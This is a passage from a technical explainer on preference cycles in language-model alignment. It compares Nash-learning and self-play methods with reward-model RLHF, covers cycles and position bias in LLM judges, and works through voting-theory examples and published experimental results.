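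The theorem is still relevant to developers who collect a few votes per comparison, because their data may contain cycles that are absent from the population's preferences. But Munos and colleagues define the preference function in terms of a randomly chosen person's preference, and under the Luce model, there is no reason to prefer a Nash policy to a reward model for that function. Liu, Long and colleagues leave open what happens when the number of people grows along with the number of answers.

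### A cycle somewhere is not enough

Even a real cycle may not change the best policy. Liu, Long and colleagues give an example with four answers in which the first three form a cycle and the fourth beats them 53%, 52% and 51% of the time. The fourth is a Condorcet winer, so the Nash policy always gives it. It also has the highest average win rate, so a Bradley-Terry model fitted to evenly sampled pairs would rank it first too. A policy that maximises the fitted reward would therefore also give the fourth answer, even though no scores can represent the cycle among the other three.

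The Nash policy has to mix answers only if there is no Condorcet winner. If there are no ties, the lack of a Condorcet winner always implies a cycle, but cycles can also occur when there is a winner. Even when the Nash policy mixes, it may leave out some answers in the cycle. In another of their examples, four answers form a single loop, but the Nash policy gives three of them a third of the time each and never gives the fourth, which wins only 4/9 of its matches against that mixture.

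They also calculate how often a Condorcet winner exists under the Luce model. For n answers and m people, the probability shrinks roughly in proportion to

n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉),

where ⌈m/2⌉ is half of m, rounded up. With three people, this is 1/√n, so multiplying the number of answers by 100 makes a winner about ten times less likely, apart from logarithmic factors. With an even number of people it is 1/n.

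This result has the same limitation as the one about cycles, because the answer with the largest weight is always the population's Condorcet winner. The limit on the weights is also unrealistic for a language model, whose possible answers include gibberish. If the best answer beats the worst 99.9% of the time, its weight must be 999 times as large. For a panel of three, the theorem's upper bound on the probability of a winner stays above 100% until there are more than e^16,000 answers. There are only about e^1176 possible answers of 100 tokens, so the bound gives no information about them. Liu, Long and colleagues note that people usually rank only a few answers in practice.

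### Why human votes are hard to use

Measuring majority cycles directly requires many people to compare every pair among at least three answers to the same prompt. Most preference data were collected for other purposes. In PRISM, a data set from 2024, about 1,500 people rated answers in conversations they had started themselves, so different people rarely judged the same answers. A single set of ratings also cannot express a cycle.

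MT-Bench comes closer, because its human judges compared pairs of answers from six models. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) counts 3,355 human judgements on 1,814 pairs. The benchmark has 80 conversations with two turns each, so six models give 2,400 possible pairs and 3,200 possible triples. Only 961 pairs received more than one judgement. If these were spread evenly, about 200 triples would have at least two votes on every pair, and two votes can easily cancel out.

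Panels this small can also miss a real cycle or show one that the population doesn't have. A population made up of Condorcet's three equal groups has a majority cycle, but three people drawn at random reveal it only if they come from three different groups, which happens 22% of the time. In a population with no majority preference, the preferences of three people drawn at random form a cycle 5.6% of the time.

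Language-model judges can compare far more pairs than people can, but their cycles are a poor substitute for those of a population. Majority cycles depend on people disagreeing, and a judge whose certainty barely reflects that disagreement is unlikely to have the same cycles. Wang, Zhang and Choi tested whether language-model judges were less certain where people disagreed more, using the 961 pairs with several human votes. The correlation was weak in most settings, and there was none when Llama-3.1-8B chose directly between two answers.

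### Cycles in language-model judges

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) measured how often GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo produced cycles when judging answers to AlpacaEval's 805 prompts. For each prompt, the judge compared answers from three models, two at a time. The researchers showed each pair in both orders, repeated every comparison and averaged the judge's probability of choosing each answer. They counted an answer as preferred if its average was above 50%.

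The three models were chosen by how far apart they were on the AlpacaEval leaderboard. In the table, A ranks highest of the three and C lowest, except that close neighbours may be in either order.

| Gap between A and B | Gap between B and C | Cycles with GPT-4-Turbo | Cycles with GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| Large | Small | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| Small | Large | 4.0% | 22.9% |
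| Small | Small | 8.5% | 20.9% |

Three comparisons have eight possible outcomes, two of which are cycles, so a judge that tossed a coin each time would produce cycles for 25% of prompts. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was close to that, which suggests it could hardly tell the answers apart. GPT-4-Turbo did much better, but still produced cycles for 68 of the 805 prompts when all three models were similar. That row is the most relevant to preference training, because answers sampled from a single policy are also likely to be similar in quality. Both judges date from 2023, so the percentages may not apply to judges developers use in 2026.

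The measured rate of cycles depends on the method as well as the judge. A judge that follows Bradley-Terry exactly and prefers A to B and B to C 80% of the time each will prefer A to C 94% of the time, so its preference function has no cycle. But if a program asks it once about each pair and records only the winner, the three verdicts form a cycle 7.5% of the time, about as often as GPT-4-Turbo's did. Xu and colleagues largely avoided this sampling noise by averaging probabilities, so the cycles they found are better evidence of what the judge prefers on average, though some may rest on probabilities barely above 50%.

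A count of cycles ignores how strong each preference is, so they also predicted each win rate from the other two with the Bradley-Terry model and compared the prediction with the observed rate. The average discrepancy was 0.11 to 0.14 for GPT-4-Turbo and about 0.26 for GPT-3.5-Turbo, where zero is a perfect fit. They call this "soft" non-transitivity, but it can be large without any cycle. For example, if A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, all 90% of the time, the answers have a clear order. But Bradley-Terry predicts that A beats C 98.8% of the time, so the measure is above zero.

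The same distinction matters when whole models are compared. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo judge 20 models against one another and averaged the win rates over all prompts. None of the 1,140 possible triples of models formed a cycle. In one case, two models tied and the second beat a third 68% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, the first should also have beaten the third 68% of the time, but it won 72%. They treat this as a subtle violation of transitivity, but the three models can still be ranked consistently. Averaging over prompts can produce such a gap even if the win rates on each prompt follow Bradley-Terry, because their average generally doesn't.

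They were concerned about leaderboards that compare every model with one fixed opponent. When they used each of the 20 models as the opponent in turn, only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout. To handle intransitive judgements when ranking models, they recommend having all the models play one another and fitting a single Bradley-Terry score to each. This raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, from 95.0% to 96.4%.

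### Position bias and what remains

Many language-model judges favour an answer because of its place in the prompt. If a judge always picks the first answer, and a program shows it A before B, B before C and C before A, its choices form a cycle regardless of the answers' content. If the order within each pair is random, such a judge produces cycles in 25% of triples.

Xu and colleagues swapped the order of the answers and separated the prompts on which at least one of the three preferences reversed from those on which none did. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, more than 96% of prompts had a reversal, so most of its cycles provide little evidence about the answers themselves. GPT-4-Turbo was much more stable. Its cycles were more common where a preference reversed, but some occurred where none did, so position bias cannot explain all of them.

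Showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results gave GPT-4-Turbo 17% to 44% fewer cycles than showing it in one random order. Averaging gave GPT-3.5-Turbo slightly more cycles, and its averages were often close to 50%. A training program that asks a strong judge only once per pair will therefore probably get more cycles than the table shows.

Wang, Zhang and Choi found that the timing of the averaging also matters. One method picks a winner in each order and calls a tie if the two winners differ. The other averages the judge's probabilities across both orders, then picks a winner. In one test on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known winners, averaging first raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 56.7% to 73.1%. When a judge picks different winners in the two orders, the strength of its two preferences still contains useful information about which answer is better.

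Asking the judge to reason before it decides is a less reliable remedy. Xu and colleagues found that it reduced GPT-4-Turbo's position bias but increased the number of cycles. Using different judges and prompts, Wang, Zhang and Choi found that it made severe position bias more common. They also found that reasoning makes a judge's probabilities more extreme, which could turn slight preferences into confident mistakes. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, a checklist of criteria reduced cycles slightly, and allowing the judge to declare a tie increased them.

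Xu and colleagues suggest that the cycles that remain after the answers are reordered come from hidden criteria in the judge, which act somewhat like rock-paper-scissors when answers are similar. This is plausible, though they did not identify the criteria. A simple preference for longer answers couldn't cause cycles, because it would rank all the answers by length. The judge would have to weigh criteria differently from one pair to the next, for example by deciding one comparison on accuracy and another on style. Tversky explained his participants' choices in much the same way.

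### Scores can also form cycles

A judge that scores each answer separately has no position bias of this kind, and comparing answers by single scores cannot produce a cycle. But a language model assigns a probability to every possible score, and some ways of comparing these distributions can produce cycles.

Whether a program finds a cycle can depend on how it compares a judge's scores. Suppose the judge spreads its scores evenly over 2, 4 and 9 for answer A, over 1, 6 and 8 for B, and over 3, 5 and 7 for C, like the three policies that pick numbers from 1 to 9 in the example from Munos and colleagues. If the program ranks each pair by which answer is more likely to outscore the other, it will find the same cycle as in that example. If it compares average scores, it will find a three-way tie, since all three averages are 5.

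Wang, Zhang and Choi tested both ways of comparing scores. When the judges gave scores without reasoning first, the two methods were almost equally accurate:

| Judge | Test set | Comparing averages | Comparing chances of a higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | RewardBench | 88.0% | 87.8% |
| GPT-4o | MT-Bench | 83.2% | 83.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RewardBench | 79.3% | 78.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MT-Bench | 81.5% | 81.4% |

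Allowing cycles therefore made little difference to how well the judge agreed with people. This was a weak test of the question, because RewardBench gives one correct winner for each pair, and the group measured accuracy on MT-Bench only for pairs where all the human votes agreed.

### From triples to a missing best answer

SPPO's training program already compares all ten pairs among five answers, so a developer could count the cycles at no extra cost. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, use a method that Kendall and Smith introduced for checking human judges. In every triple without a cycle, exactly one answer beats the other two. An answer with s wins beats s(s − 1)/2 pairs of others, so the number of cyclic triples among n answers is

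T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ s(s − 1)/2.

If five answers have 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 wins, there are 10 − (6 + 1 + 1) = 2 three-way cycles. Both are among the lower four answers, and the answer with four wins is a Condorcet winner. A developer needs to know how many cycles there are and whether they affect the top answer, and can work out both from the win totals.

Kendall and Smith's coefficient of consistency, ζ, is 1 − T/T_max, where T is the number of cyclic triples among n answers and T_max is the largest number possible. It equals one when there are no cycles. For large n, it is approximately one minus four times the share of triples that are cyclic. A judge that picks winners at random makes about a quarter of triples cyclic, so it scores close to zero.

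Pokharel and colleagues asked Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models which homeless households should get help first and which emergency patients doctors should see first. As they added more people to the rankings, ζ levelled off, whereas it kept rising in their simulations with Bradley-Terry judges. This difference does not show that the models' real judgements depart from a scalar score. If the cases are random draws from one population, the expected share of cyclic triples is the same for any number of cases. The simulated scores probably spread further apart with more items, which would make cycles rarer and raise ζ.

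The same reasoning applies to answers sampled from one policy. More samples don't change the expected share of triples that cycle, but they make a Condorcet winner less likely. The size of this effect depends on what causes the cycles. Suppose a judge has a true ranking but reverses each comparison independently with probability e. Three answers then form a cycle with probability e(1 − e). The first two rows of the table use values of e that match GPT-4-Turbo's lowest and highest cycle rates, and the last row treats each comparison as a coin toss.

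| Comparisons reversed | Cycle among three answers | No Condorcet winner among five | No Condorcet winner among eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2% | 4.0% | 12% | 22% |
| 9.3% | 8.5% | 25% | 44% |
| 50% | 25% | 69% | 94% |

Under this assumption, a cycle rate of 8.5% would leave nearly half of all sets of eight answers without a Condorcet winner. Real judges probably reverse close comparisons more often than easy ones, so a clearly superior answer would remain the Condorcet winner more often than the table suggests. A set can also lack a winner without any conflict of preferences. Every set in the table has a true best answer, so a Nash policy trained on the recorded verdicts would mix answers only because of the judge's mistakes.

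Repeating the comparisons helps to tell mistakes from stable preferences. Pokharel and colleagues point out that a judge can be consistent without being repeatable, or the reverse. A judge that makes up a random ranking each time never produces a cycle, but its rankings are worthless. Another might produce the same cycles every time and so always lead to the same final ranking. In their tests, Llama produced the fewest cycles, while Qwen's rankings changed least between runs. They summarise earlier studies as finding that cycles are common in language-model judgements, vary with the model and the task, and get worse with weaker judges.

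### Treating cycles as errors

Some developers remove cycles from their data. ELSPR, published in 2025, cleans the data used to train judges by filtering out verdicts that create cycles, which it treats as a sign of poor or ambiguous data. INPO's training program has a similar effect, because it discards a prompt if the supposed best answer loses to the supposed worst.

Benchmarks can hide cycles by keeping only pairs with unanimous votes. When Wang, Zhang and Choi measured accuracy on MT-Bench, they kept only the 1,132 of 1,814 pairs on which every human vote chose the same winner. This makes sense for testing accuracy, since the other pairs have no agreed answer. But suppose the same people vote on all three pairs in a triple, and each person's preferences are consistent. Unanimous votes then cannot form a cycle, so any majority cycle would have to include at least one excluded pair.

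Filtering out cycles is reasonable if they come from position bias or chance, as most of GPT-3.5-Turbo's probably do. If they come from groups of people who want different things, filtering removes the evidence that a scalar reward is inadequate, and any method trained on the remaining data will seem not to need a way to handle cycles. To tell which is the case, a developer could collect new votes on the cyclic triples, from more people and with the answers in both orders, before deciding whether to discard them.

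## Tests on preferences built to cycle, and the dispute over the right answer

Because it is hard to tell which real preferences cycle, some researchers have built artificial preferences with a known cycle, computed the Nash policy and checked whether training finds it. COMAL's three-answer game is one such test. Two other tests compare self-play directly with a reward model.

### Three groups and three options

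Swamy and colleagues gave a small neural network three options and no prompt. They simulated three groups, each with an opinion about only one pair of options. A share a of the population preferred option 2 to option 3, a share b preferred 3 to 1, and a share c preferred 1 to 2. No individual had cyclic preferences, but the pooled preferences always formed a cycle. The Nash policy for this population picks options 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities a, b and c. The researchers could therefore vary the shares and check whether the learned policy changed to match.

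They trained for 50 million steps and recorded how often the network chose each option over the whole run. SPO matched the computed Nash policy almost exactly for a range of shares. The baseline, which used the same reinforcement learning algorithm with a reward model, typically ended up choosing a single option.

This baseline was stronger than ordinary RLHF because the program refitted the reward model after every 16 policy updates. Swamy and colleagues gave the baseline a bonus for random choices that was 100 times as large as SPO's, because with a smaller bonus or less frequent refitting the baseline settled on an arbitrary option too early. More frequent refitting made training unstable. The result is evidence against the earlier suggestion that RLHF finds the Nash policy if developers repeat it often enough, though it comes from one implementation on a toy problem.

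The test's measure also matches SPO's theorem, which applies to the average policy, so a final policy that was still cycling would have passed.

Such circling also appeared in a second experiment, in which the policy controlled a simulated four-legged robot on a flat surface. The oracle compared the robot's positions at the end of each episode. A position lost to any position in the 45-degree slice ahead of it, and within a slice the oracle preferred positions further from the centre, up to a limit. The Nash policy is too complex to compute, but by symmetry it should spread the robot's final positions evenly around the centre. Over tens of millions of training steps, the final position moved in full circles with a radius of about 10, so the average over training appeared to match the Nash policy. But a policy that puts the robot in only one part of the circle at a given point in training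 will lose to a rival that always stops slightly ahead.

### Simulated voters and favourite colours

In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero and colleagues ran a similar test on a language model, Google's two-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The prompt asked for the model's favourite colour. The researchers generated 2,048 comparisons by repeatedly picking two colours and a random voter from an invented population. They trained one copy of the model with SPO and another with PPO on a reward model fitted to the comparisons.

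| Simulated voters | Nash policy | SPO model | RLHF model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three prefer blue to red, two prefer red to blue | Blue | Blue, almost always | Blue, almost always |
| The same five, with green added | Blue | Blue, almost always | Red, almost always |
| Three voters whose rankings form a cycle | One third each | About one third each | Green, always |

In the second row, the three voters who prefer blue rank the colours blue, red, green, and the other two rank them red, green, blue. These are the rankings from the earlier five-person example, in which the Condorcet winner (here blue) has a lower average win rate than its rival (here red). RLHF switched from blue to red because the researchers added a colour that nobody ranks first, and more data would not reverse the switch.

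The result in the third row has a different cause. All three colours have an average win rate of 50%, so an exact Bradley-Terry fit to unlimited data would give them equal scores. With 2,048 comparisons, chance typically separates two fitted scores by about 0.06. The researchers trained without a KL penalty, so even a gap this small makes one colour the only best answer. With a penalty of strength τ = 0.1, the same gap would change the ratio between two colours' probabilities by a factor of only about 1.9. Maura-Rivero and colleagues accept that a penalty would reduce the problem, but object that it does so by keeping the model close to its state before alignment.

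The comparison gave SPO several advantages. Its oracle looked up the share of voters who preferred each colour, while RLHF had to learn a reward model from individual choices. SPO trained for 30 epochs and RLHF for four. The program also drew a tenth of each SPO batch uniformly from all the colours, so that SPO never stopped trying any of them, and it returned a mixture of all the policies from training. The experiment confirms that the two methods have different targets, but it doesn't show how well either would reach its target with real prompts and responses.

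Maura-Rivero and colleagues also conclude from the first two rows that maximal lotteries are independent of irrelevant alternatives, meaning that adding green should not affect the choice between red and blue. That holds in this example but not in their cyclic one. Without green, the Nash policy always answers red, because two of the three voters prefer red to blue. With green, it answers red and blue equally often. Brandl and Brandt proved in 2020 that maximal lotteries satisfy a different version of independence, which concerns the group's preference between two lotteries and doesn't require the probabilities of red and blue to keep the same ratio.

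### What voting theory settles

Both tests count the Nash policy as the correct answer. Its supporters point out that no rival beats it more than half the time and that it always gives the Condorcet winner if there is one. When there is no such winner, a weaker guarantee applies. If there are no ties, the Nash policy only gives answers from the Smith set, which is the smallest group of answers that each beat every answer outside the group. Maura-Rivero and colleagues suggest that, for a request to summarise the French Revolution, this set might contain many good summaries, none of which beats all the others. In the second colour test the Smith set contains only blue, so RLHF's answer was outside it.

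These properties do not depend on using the win rate as the payoff. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, replaced the payoff P(y beats y') with Ψ(P(y beats y')) for an arbitrary function Ψ. They proved that the game always selects the Condorcet winner if and only if two conditions hold. A win rate above one half must pay at least as much as a tie, and a win rate below one half must pay less than a tie. If Ψ is continuous, the game is guaranteed to stay within the Smith set only if, in addition,

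Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2),

so that one player's gain relative to a tie equals the other's loss.

The log-odds function, Ψ(t) = log(t / (1 − t)), meets this condition. Under Bradley-Terry, the log-odds of winning equal the difference between the two scores, so the game reduces to ordinary reward maximisation. With cyclic preferences, the equilibrium is a mixture, but a different one from the mixture that the win rate gives. The table shows the equilibrium of three games for the A-B-C example.

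| Payoff | A | B | C | Best rival's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 37.5% | 12.5% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Log-odds | 34.8% | 10.2% | 55.1% | 52.6% (B) |
| Majority winner only | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 60.0% (A) |

The Smith set here contains every answer, so all three mixtures stay within it, and Smith consistency is no reason to prefer any of them. The arguments for the first row are the 50% guarantee and Brandl and colleagues' axioms about merged electorates and near-copies.

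Some researchers want a model to reflect the range of opinion instead of picking a winner. If 60% of people prefer one of two answers, such a model would give that answer 60% of the time. This goal, called preference matching, conflicts with choosing the Condorcet winner, which would mean giving that answer every time. Shi and colleagues prove that no smooth payoff computed from pairwise preferences can guarantee a unique equilibrium that achieves preference matching, even when the preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model.

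### Average satisfaction

Winning comparisons is only a proxy for satisfying people. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, asked how much average satisfaction a method can lose by learning from comparisons alone. In their model, each person assigns every answer a utility u between 0 and 1 and chooses between answers with some randomness:

P(the person picks y over y') = σ(κ · (u(y) − u(y'))).

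A larger κ means more reliable choices. With κ = 5, a person whose two utilities differ by 0.2 picks the better answer 73% of the time. Each person follows Bradley-Terry, but people have different utilities, so their pooled preferences may not follow it. A method's distortion is the highest average utility any permitted policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy it produces, in the worst possible population.

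For the Nash policy the distortion is at most

(κ/2) · (1 + e^(−κ)) / (1 − e^(−κ)),

which is close to κ/2 when κ is large. The bound comes from replacing the logistic curve with straight lines. For any utilities v and w between 0 and 1,

σ(κ · (v − w)) − 1/2 ≤ (κ/4) · v − h · w, where h = σ(κ) − 1/2.

Let v be the utility of an answer from the Nash policy and w the utility of an answer from the best permitted policy. Averaging over people and answers turns the left side into the Nash policy's win rate minus one half, which cannot be negative. So κ/4 times the Nash policy's average utility must be at least h times the best policy's. The ratio of the best policy's average utility to the Nash policy's is therefore at most κ/(4h), which equals the bound above. With κ = 5, the Nash policy achieves at least 39% of the best average utility.

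No method can guarantee more if each person judges only one pair. Even if people judge several pairs, the same limit applies to a broad class of methods that includes RLHF and Nash learning.

Without a KL limit, RLHF's distortion is at least about κ, twice that of the Nash policy, and at most of order κ². When policies must stay within a fixed KL divergence of the reference policy, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with κ, and it has no bound that depends on κ alone if the two answers in each comparison are not drawn independently. The Nash policy keeps its bound under this limit because it must at least tie with every permitted policy, including the best one. DPO is equivalent to RLHF in this model, so the same results apply to it.

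Gölz and colleagues assume a single prompt, a finite list of answers, unlimited comparisons and a policy that can take any permitted form. They also assume that everyone has the same κ and that people's utilities are on a common scale, so they can be averaged. These are strong assumptions, but the result gives even someone who doesn't care about winning comparisons the best reason so far to prefer the Nash policy. It is a worst-case result, so RLHF can still do better in a particular population.

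### Strength of preference

The five colour voters can illustrate this. Suppose the three who prefer blue give it a utility of 1, red 0.9 and green 0, while the other two give red 1, green 0.5 and blue 0. Red's average utility is then 0.94 and blue's is 0.60. If κ = 20, people choose quite reliably, and blue beats red 52.8% of the time. The Nash policy therefore always answers blue. RLHF answers red, which three voters like slightly less than blue and two like far more. That answer counted against RLHF in the colour test, but it is the better one by average utility.

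If κ = 5, both methods choose red. The three people who barely prefer blue to red now pick blue only 62% of the time, while the two who strongly prefer red almost always pick it, so red wins 62% of comparisons overall. How inconsistently people choose thus indicates how much they care, and the Nash policy reflects this because it depends on win rates. As choices become more consistent, this information disappears and the distortion bound weakens.

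The objection that the Nash policy ignores strength of preference is therefore only partly right, and it applies to any method that learns from pairwise choices. In this example, RLHF chose red because red easily beats green, without measuring how strongly anyone preferred it. Under the model of Gölz and colleagues, many repeated comparisons by one person would reveal that person's utilities up to a constant. Preference data sets rarely contain such comparisons, and the Nash policy would not benefit from them because it uses only pooled win rates.

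### Random answers and group sizes

When preferences are cyclic, a user who asks once gets a randomly drawn answer. In the A-B-C example, one user in eight gets B, even though judges prefer A to B nine times out of ten. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that this randomness is undesirable where people need consistent or decisive answers.

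One reply is that language models already answer at random, and that the Nash policy mixes answers only when no single answer beats all the others. In a cycle, a majority would also prefer a particular alternative to any fixed answer. Swamy and colleagues see the mixture as a way to avoid displeasing the same large group every time. This argument is stronger for a system that serves many people than for one person with one question.

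Developers can also lose the guarantee without noticing, because many applications reduce randomness by making the model choose its most likely output. In the A-B-C example, choosing the most likely whole answer turns the Nash policy into one that always answers C. That policy has a worse guarantee than the scalar-reward policy, which always answers A. A developer who plans to remove the randomness therefore has no reason to train for a mixture.

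Nor do the probabilities represent groups fairly. Suppose 45% of people rank the answers A, B, C, another 35% rank them B, C, A, and the remaining 20% rank them C, A, B. Pásztor and colleagues show that the Nash probability of each answer is one minus twice the size of one group:

- A has probability 1 − 2 × 20% = 60%.
- B has probability 1 − 2 × 45% = 10%.
- C has probability 1 − 2 × 35% = 30%.

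The middle group gets its favourite, B, only 10% of the time, while the smallest group gets its favourite, C, 30% of the time, because an answer's weight depends on the margin between the other two. The same thing happens in the SPO experiment. If 60% of people care only that option 2 is better than option 3, and the other two groups are the same size, the Nash policy picks option 1 in 60% of cases and splits the rest equally between options 2 and 3.

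Without a cycle, minorities can get nothing. If 51% of people prefer one of two answers, the Nash policy always gives that answer.

A rule called random dictatorship does match group sizes. It picks a person at random and gives that person's favourite answer, so the three groups' favourites, A, B and C, would appear 45%, 35% and 20% of the time. Maura-Rivero and colleagues suggest that a language model already behaves somewhat like this before preference training, with writers weighted by how much text they contributed. But under random dictatorship, an answer that everyone ranks second would never appear, even if it beat every other answer in a majority vote. Developers have to choose between representing groups in proportion and finding answers that most people prefer to the alternatives.

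### Committing first and revising afterwards

Pásztor and colleagues avoid the mixture by having the players move in turn. In their method, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, a Leader writes an answer and a Follower sees it before writing another. The Follower tries to beat that particular answer. The Leader tries to choose an answer that is hard to beat, so the objective is

max over Leaders of min over Followers of P(Leader's answer beats Follower's answer),

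with a separate KL penalty for each player. Without the penalties there is always a solution in which neither player randomises. The Follower knows exactly which answer it has to beat, so the Leader gains nothing by being unpredictable.

With the 45%, 35% and 20% groups, the Leader answers A because the best reply to it, C, wins only 55% of the time, while the best replies to B and C win 65% and 80%. The Leader gives up the 50% guarantee in exchange for a predictable answer. The Follower replies to A with C, to C with B and to B with A, so a user who keeps asking for another answer will see all three.

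Pásztor and colleagues see this as the main benefit, because the model learns from a population but then has to satisfy one person. With three equal groups and a Leader that picks evenly, the user has a 67% chance of seeing their favourite within two answers and a 100% chance within three. Independent draws from the Nash policy give 56% and 70%. Most of this advantage comes from not repeating an answer, since a program that drew from the Nash policy but skipped answers it had already shown would reach the same 67% and 100%.

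Pásztor and colleagues trained one language model to play both the Leader and the Follower. To make it act as the Follower, they added the Leader's answer to the conversation and asked for an improvement. They trained both roles at the same time, taking larger gradient steps for the Follower so that it could keep up with the Leader. They started from a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters and fitted a preference model to HelpSteer2, a data set of 11,826 dialogues that people rated for qualities such as correctness and verbosity. They used this preference model both to provide the training signal and to evaluate the results below.

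| Answer | Wins against starting model | Wins against RLHF | Wins against Nash-MD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD | 72.1% | 60.7% | – |
| Leader | 73.4% | 61.3% | 50.3% |
| Follower, revising the Leader's answer | 80.0% | 65.6% | 59.4% |

The Leader was about even with Nash-MD. The Follower beat both, but it had to generate a second answer. Asking the Nash-MD model to improve its own answers did not help, since the revised answers won only 49.3% of the time. Training a model to revise is therefore useful whether or not preferences are cyclic.

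The Follower's 59.4% win rate against Nash-MD also suggests that Nash-MD may not have reached equilibrium. Writing a draft and then revising it counts as a policy, and a Nash policy cannot lose to any policy on average. Nash-MD was trained with a KL penalty of τ = 0.001, which could explain the loss only if the draft-and-revise policy's KL divergence from the reference policy were at least 94.

In a larger experiment with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the Follower's revisions raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, which is based on a judge's preferences, from the Leader's 35.0% to 44.6%. But the Follower's accuracy on IFEval, a test of whether a model obeys checkable instructions, was 61.9%, below the Leader's 71.7% and the starting model's 67.5%.

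### Errors in the preferences

The Nash policy can change a lot when a preference changes slightly. Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, call this problem "fragile consensus". In their test games, three answers form a cycle, and one of the three margins is slim. If A beats B 53% of the time, B beats C 80% of the time and C beats A 80% of the time, the Nash policy gives A and B 47.6% of the time each and C 4.8% of the time. If A actually beats B only 47% of the time, B beats both other answers and the Nash policy should always give B. Telling 53% from 47% reliably takes more than a thousand comparisons of that pair.

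According to Shi and colleagues, errors in the exact percentages don't change the policy if there is a Condorcet winner and the preference model gets the winner of every pair right. The second condition fails here because an error reverses a slim majority.

However, a large change in the policy need not mean a large loss. If no preference probability is wrong by more than ε, the Nash policy's guarantee falls by at most ε, because a win rate is an average of those probabilities. In this example, the outdated policy loses to B only 52.9% of the time. Scalar-reward training is steadier, since B has the highest average win rate in both cases. But it isn't safer, because always answering B loses to A 53% of the time if the original figures are right.

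Ahmed and colleagues want a guarantee that allows for such errors. They let an opponent choose both the rival policy and the preferences, as long as the preferences stay close to the estimates:

max over π of min over rivals π' and preference functions P of P(π beats π'), with the usual KL penalties.

They measure closeness by summing the KL divergence between the altered and estimated win probabilities over all pairs of answers, and this sum may not exceed a budget ρ. Finding the opponent's best choice exactly can be computationally intractable, so they solve a simpler game that gives a lower bound on the result. In theory, the average policy approaches the robust optimum at a rate of 1/√T, apart from a fixed error. Unless a further condition holds, the bound on that error is at least ρ/(4τ). In their main test, ρ = 0.2 and τ = 0.05, so the bound is at least 1 and gives no information about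 a win rate. They state that none of their experiments verifies the guarantees.

On 60 artificial games with an error budget of ρ = 0.2, the ordinary Nash policy's worst-case value was about 0.03 below the best possible, and robust training closed 96% of that gap. Robust training therefore gained about three percentage points under a generous budget, which allows the opponent to turn an even match into one that an answer wins 80% of the time. Too much protection was harmful, since policies trained with ρ = 0.4 did worse than the ordinary Nash policy in every game when the actual errors stayed within a budget of 0.05.

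They also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to summarise Reddit posts, using the preference model PairRM as the oracle. PairRM's preferences formed a cycle in 1.4% of triples of the model's own summaries. Three other language models, not used in training, then compared the robust model's summaries with Nash-MD's. The robust model won between 57.7% and 73.2% of comparisons in five of six tests and 49.2% in the sixth. These gains are larger than the artificial games would suggest. Part of the difference may be unrelated to robustness, because the robust method also trains a separate rival model, whereas Nash-MD plays against a blend of the current and reference policies.

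## Language-model training compared: what a cycle-capable method adds

A self-play algorithm can account for a preference cycle only if its preference oracle can represent one. If the oracle gives each answer a single score, its preferences on a prompt form a ranking, and the Nash policy gives the top answer. MNPO, DENPO, the practical version of DNO and half of INPO's runs used such oracles. Whether cycle-capable training helps a language model therefore depends on the preference model as well as the update rule.

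### Models that read both answers

PairRM, the pairwise preference model used as the oracle in SPPO's experiments, reads the prompt and both answers as one text, so its predictions don't have to be consistent with a ranking of the answers.

This freedom requires more computation. Comparing every pair among K answers takes K(K − 1)/2 calls, or twice as many if the program shows each pair in both orders, while a reward model needs only K.

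The order of the two answers can also change the prediction, because language models process text from left to right, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024; a different group from the one behind INPO and ONPO) point out in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*. Shuffling the order during training reduces the problem but does not remove it. P(y beats y') and P(y' beats y) may therefore not sum to one, although every convergence proof for self-play assumes that they do.

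### GPM: a vector for each answer

Zhang and colleagues' alternative, the General Preference Model (GPM), reads each answer separately and turns it into a vector. In the smallest version, each answer gets two numbers. If y has the vector (a, b) and y' has (a', b'), then

P(y beats y') = σ(a · b' − b · a').

The expression in brackets is skew-symmetric, meaning that swapping the answers changes only its sign, so the two probabilities always sum to one. The expression is the log-odds that y wins, like the difference between two scores under Bradley-Terry.

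The A-B-C example fits exactly if A has the vector (1, 0), B has (0, 2.20) and C has (−0.63, −0.41).

| Comparison | a · b' − b · a' | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1 × 2.20 − 0 × 0 = 2.20 | 90% |
| B against C | 0 × (−0.41) − 2.20 × (−0.63) = 1.39 | 80% |
| C against A | (−0.63) × 0 − (−0.41) × 1 = 0.41 | 60% |

These vectors, drawn as arrows from a common point, spread around the full circle. One answer beats another if the other answer's arrow lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from its own. A beats B because B lies a quarter turn anticlockwise from A. Continuing in the same direction leads from B to C and from C back to A.

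Bradley-Terry is the special case of GPM in which every answer has a vector of the form (r, 1). The product for two answers is then r − r', the difference between their scores. All the vectors lie in the same half of the circle, so no cycle can form.

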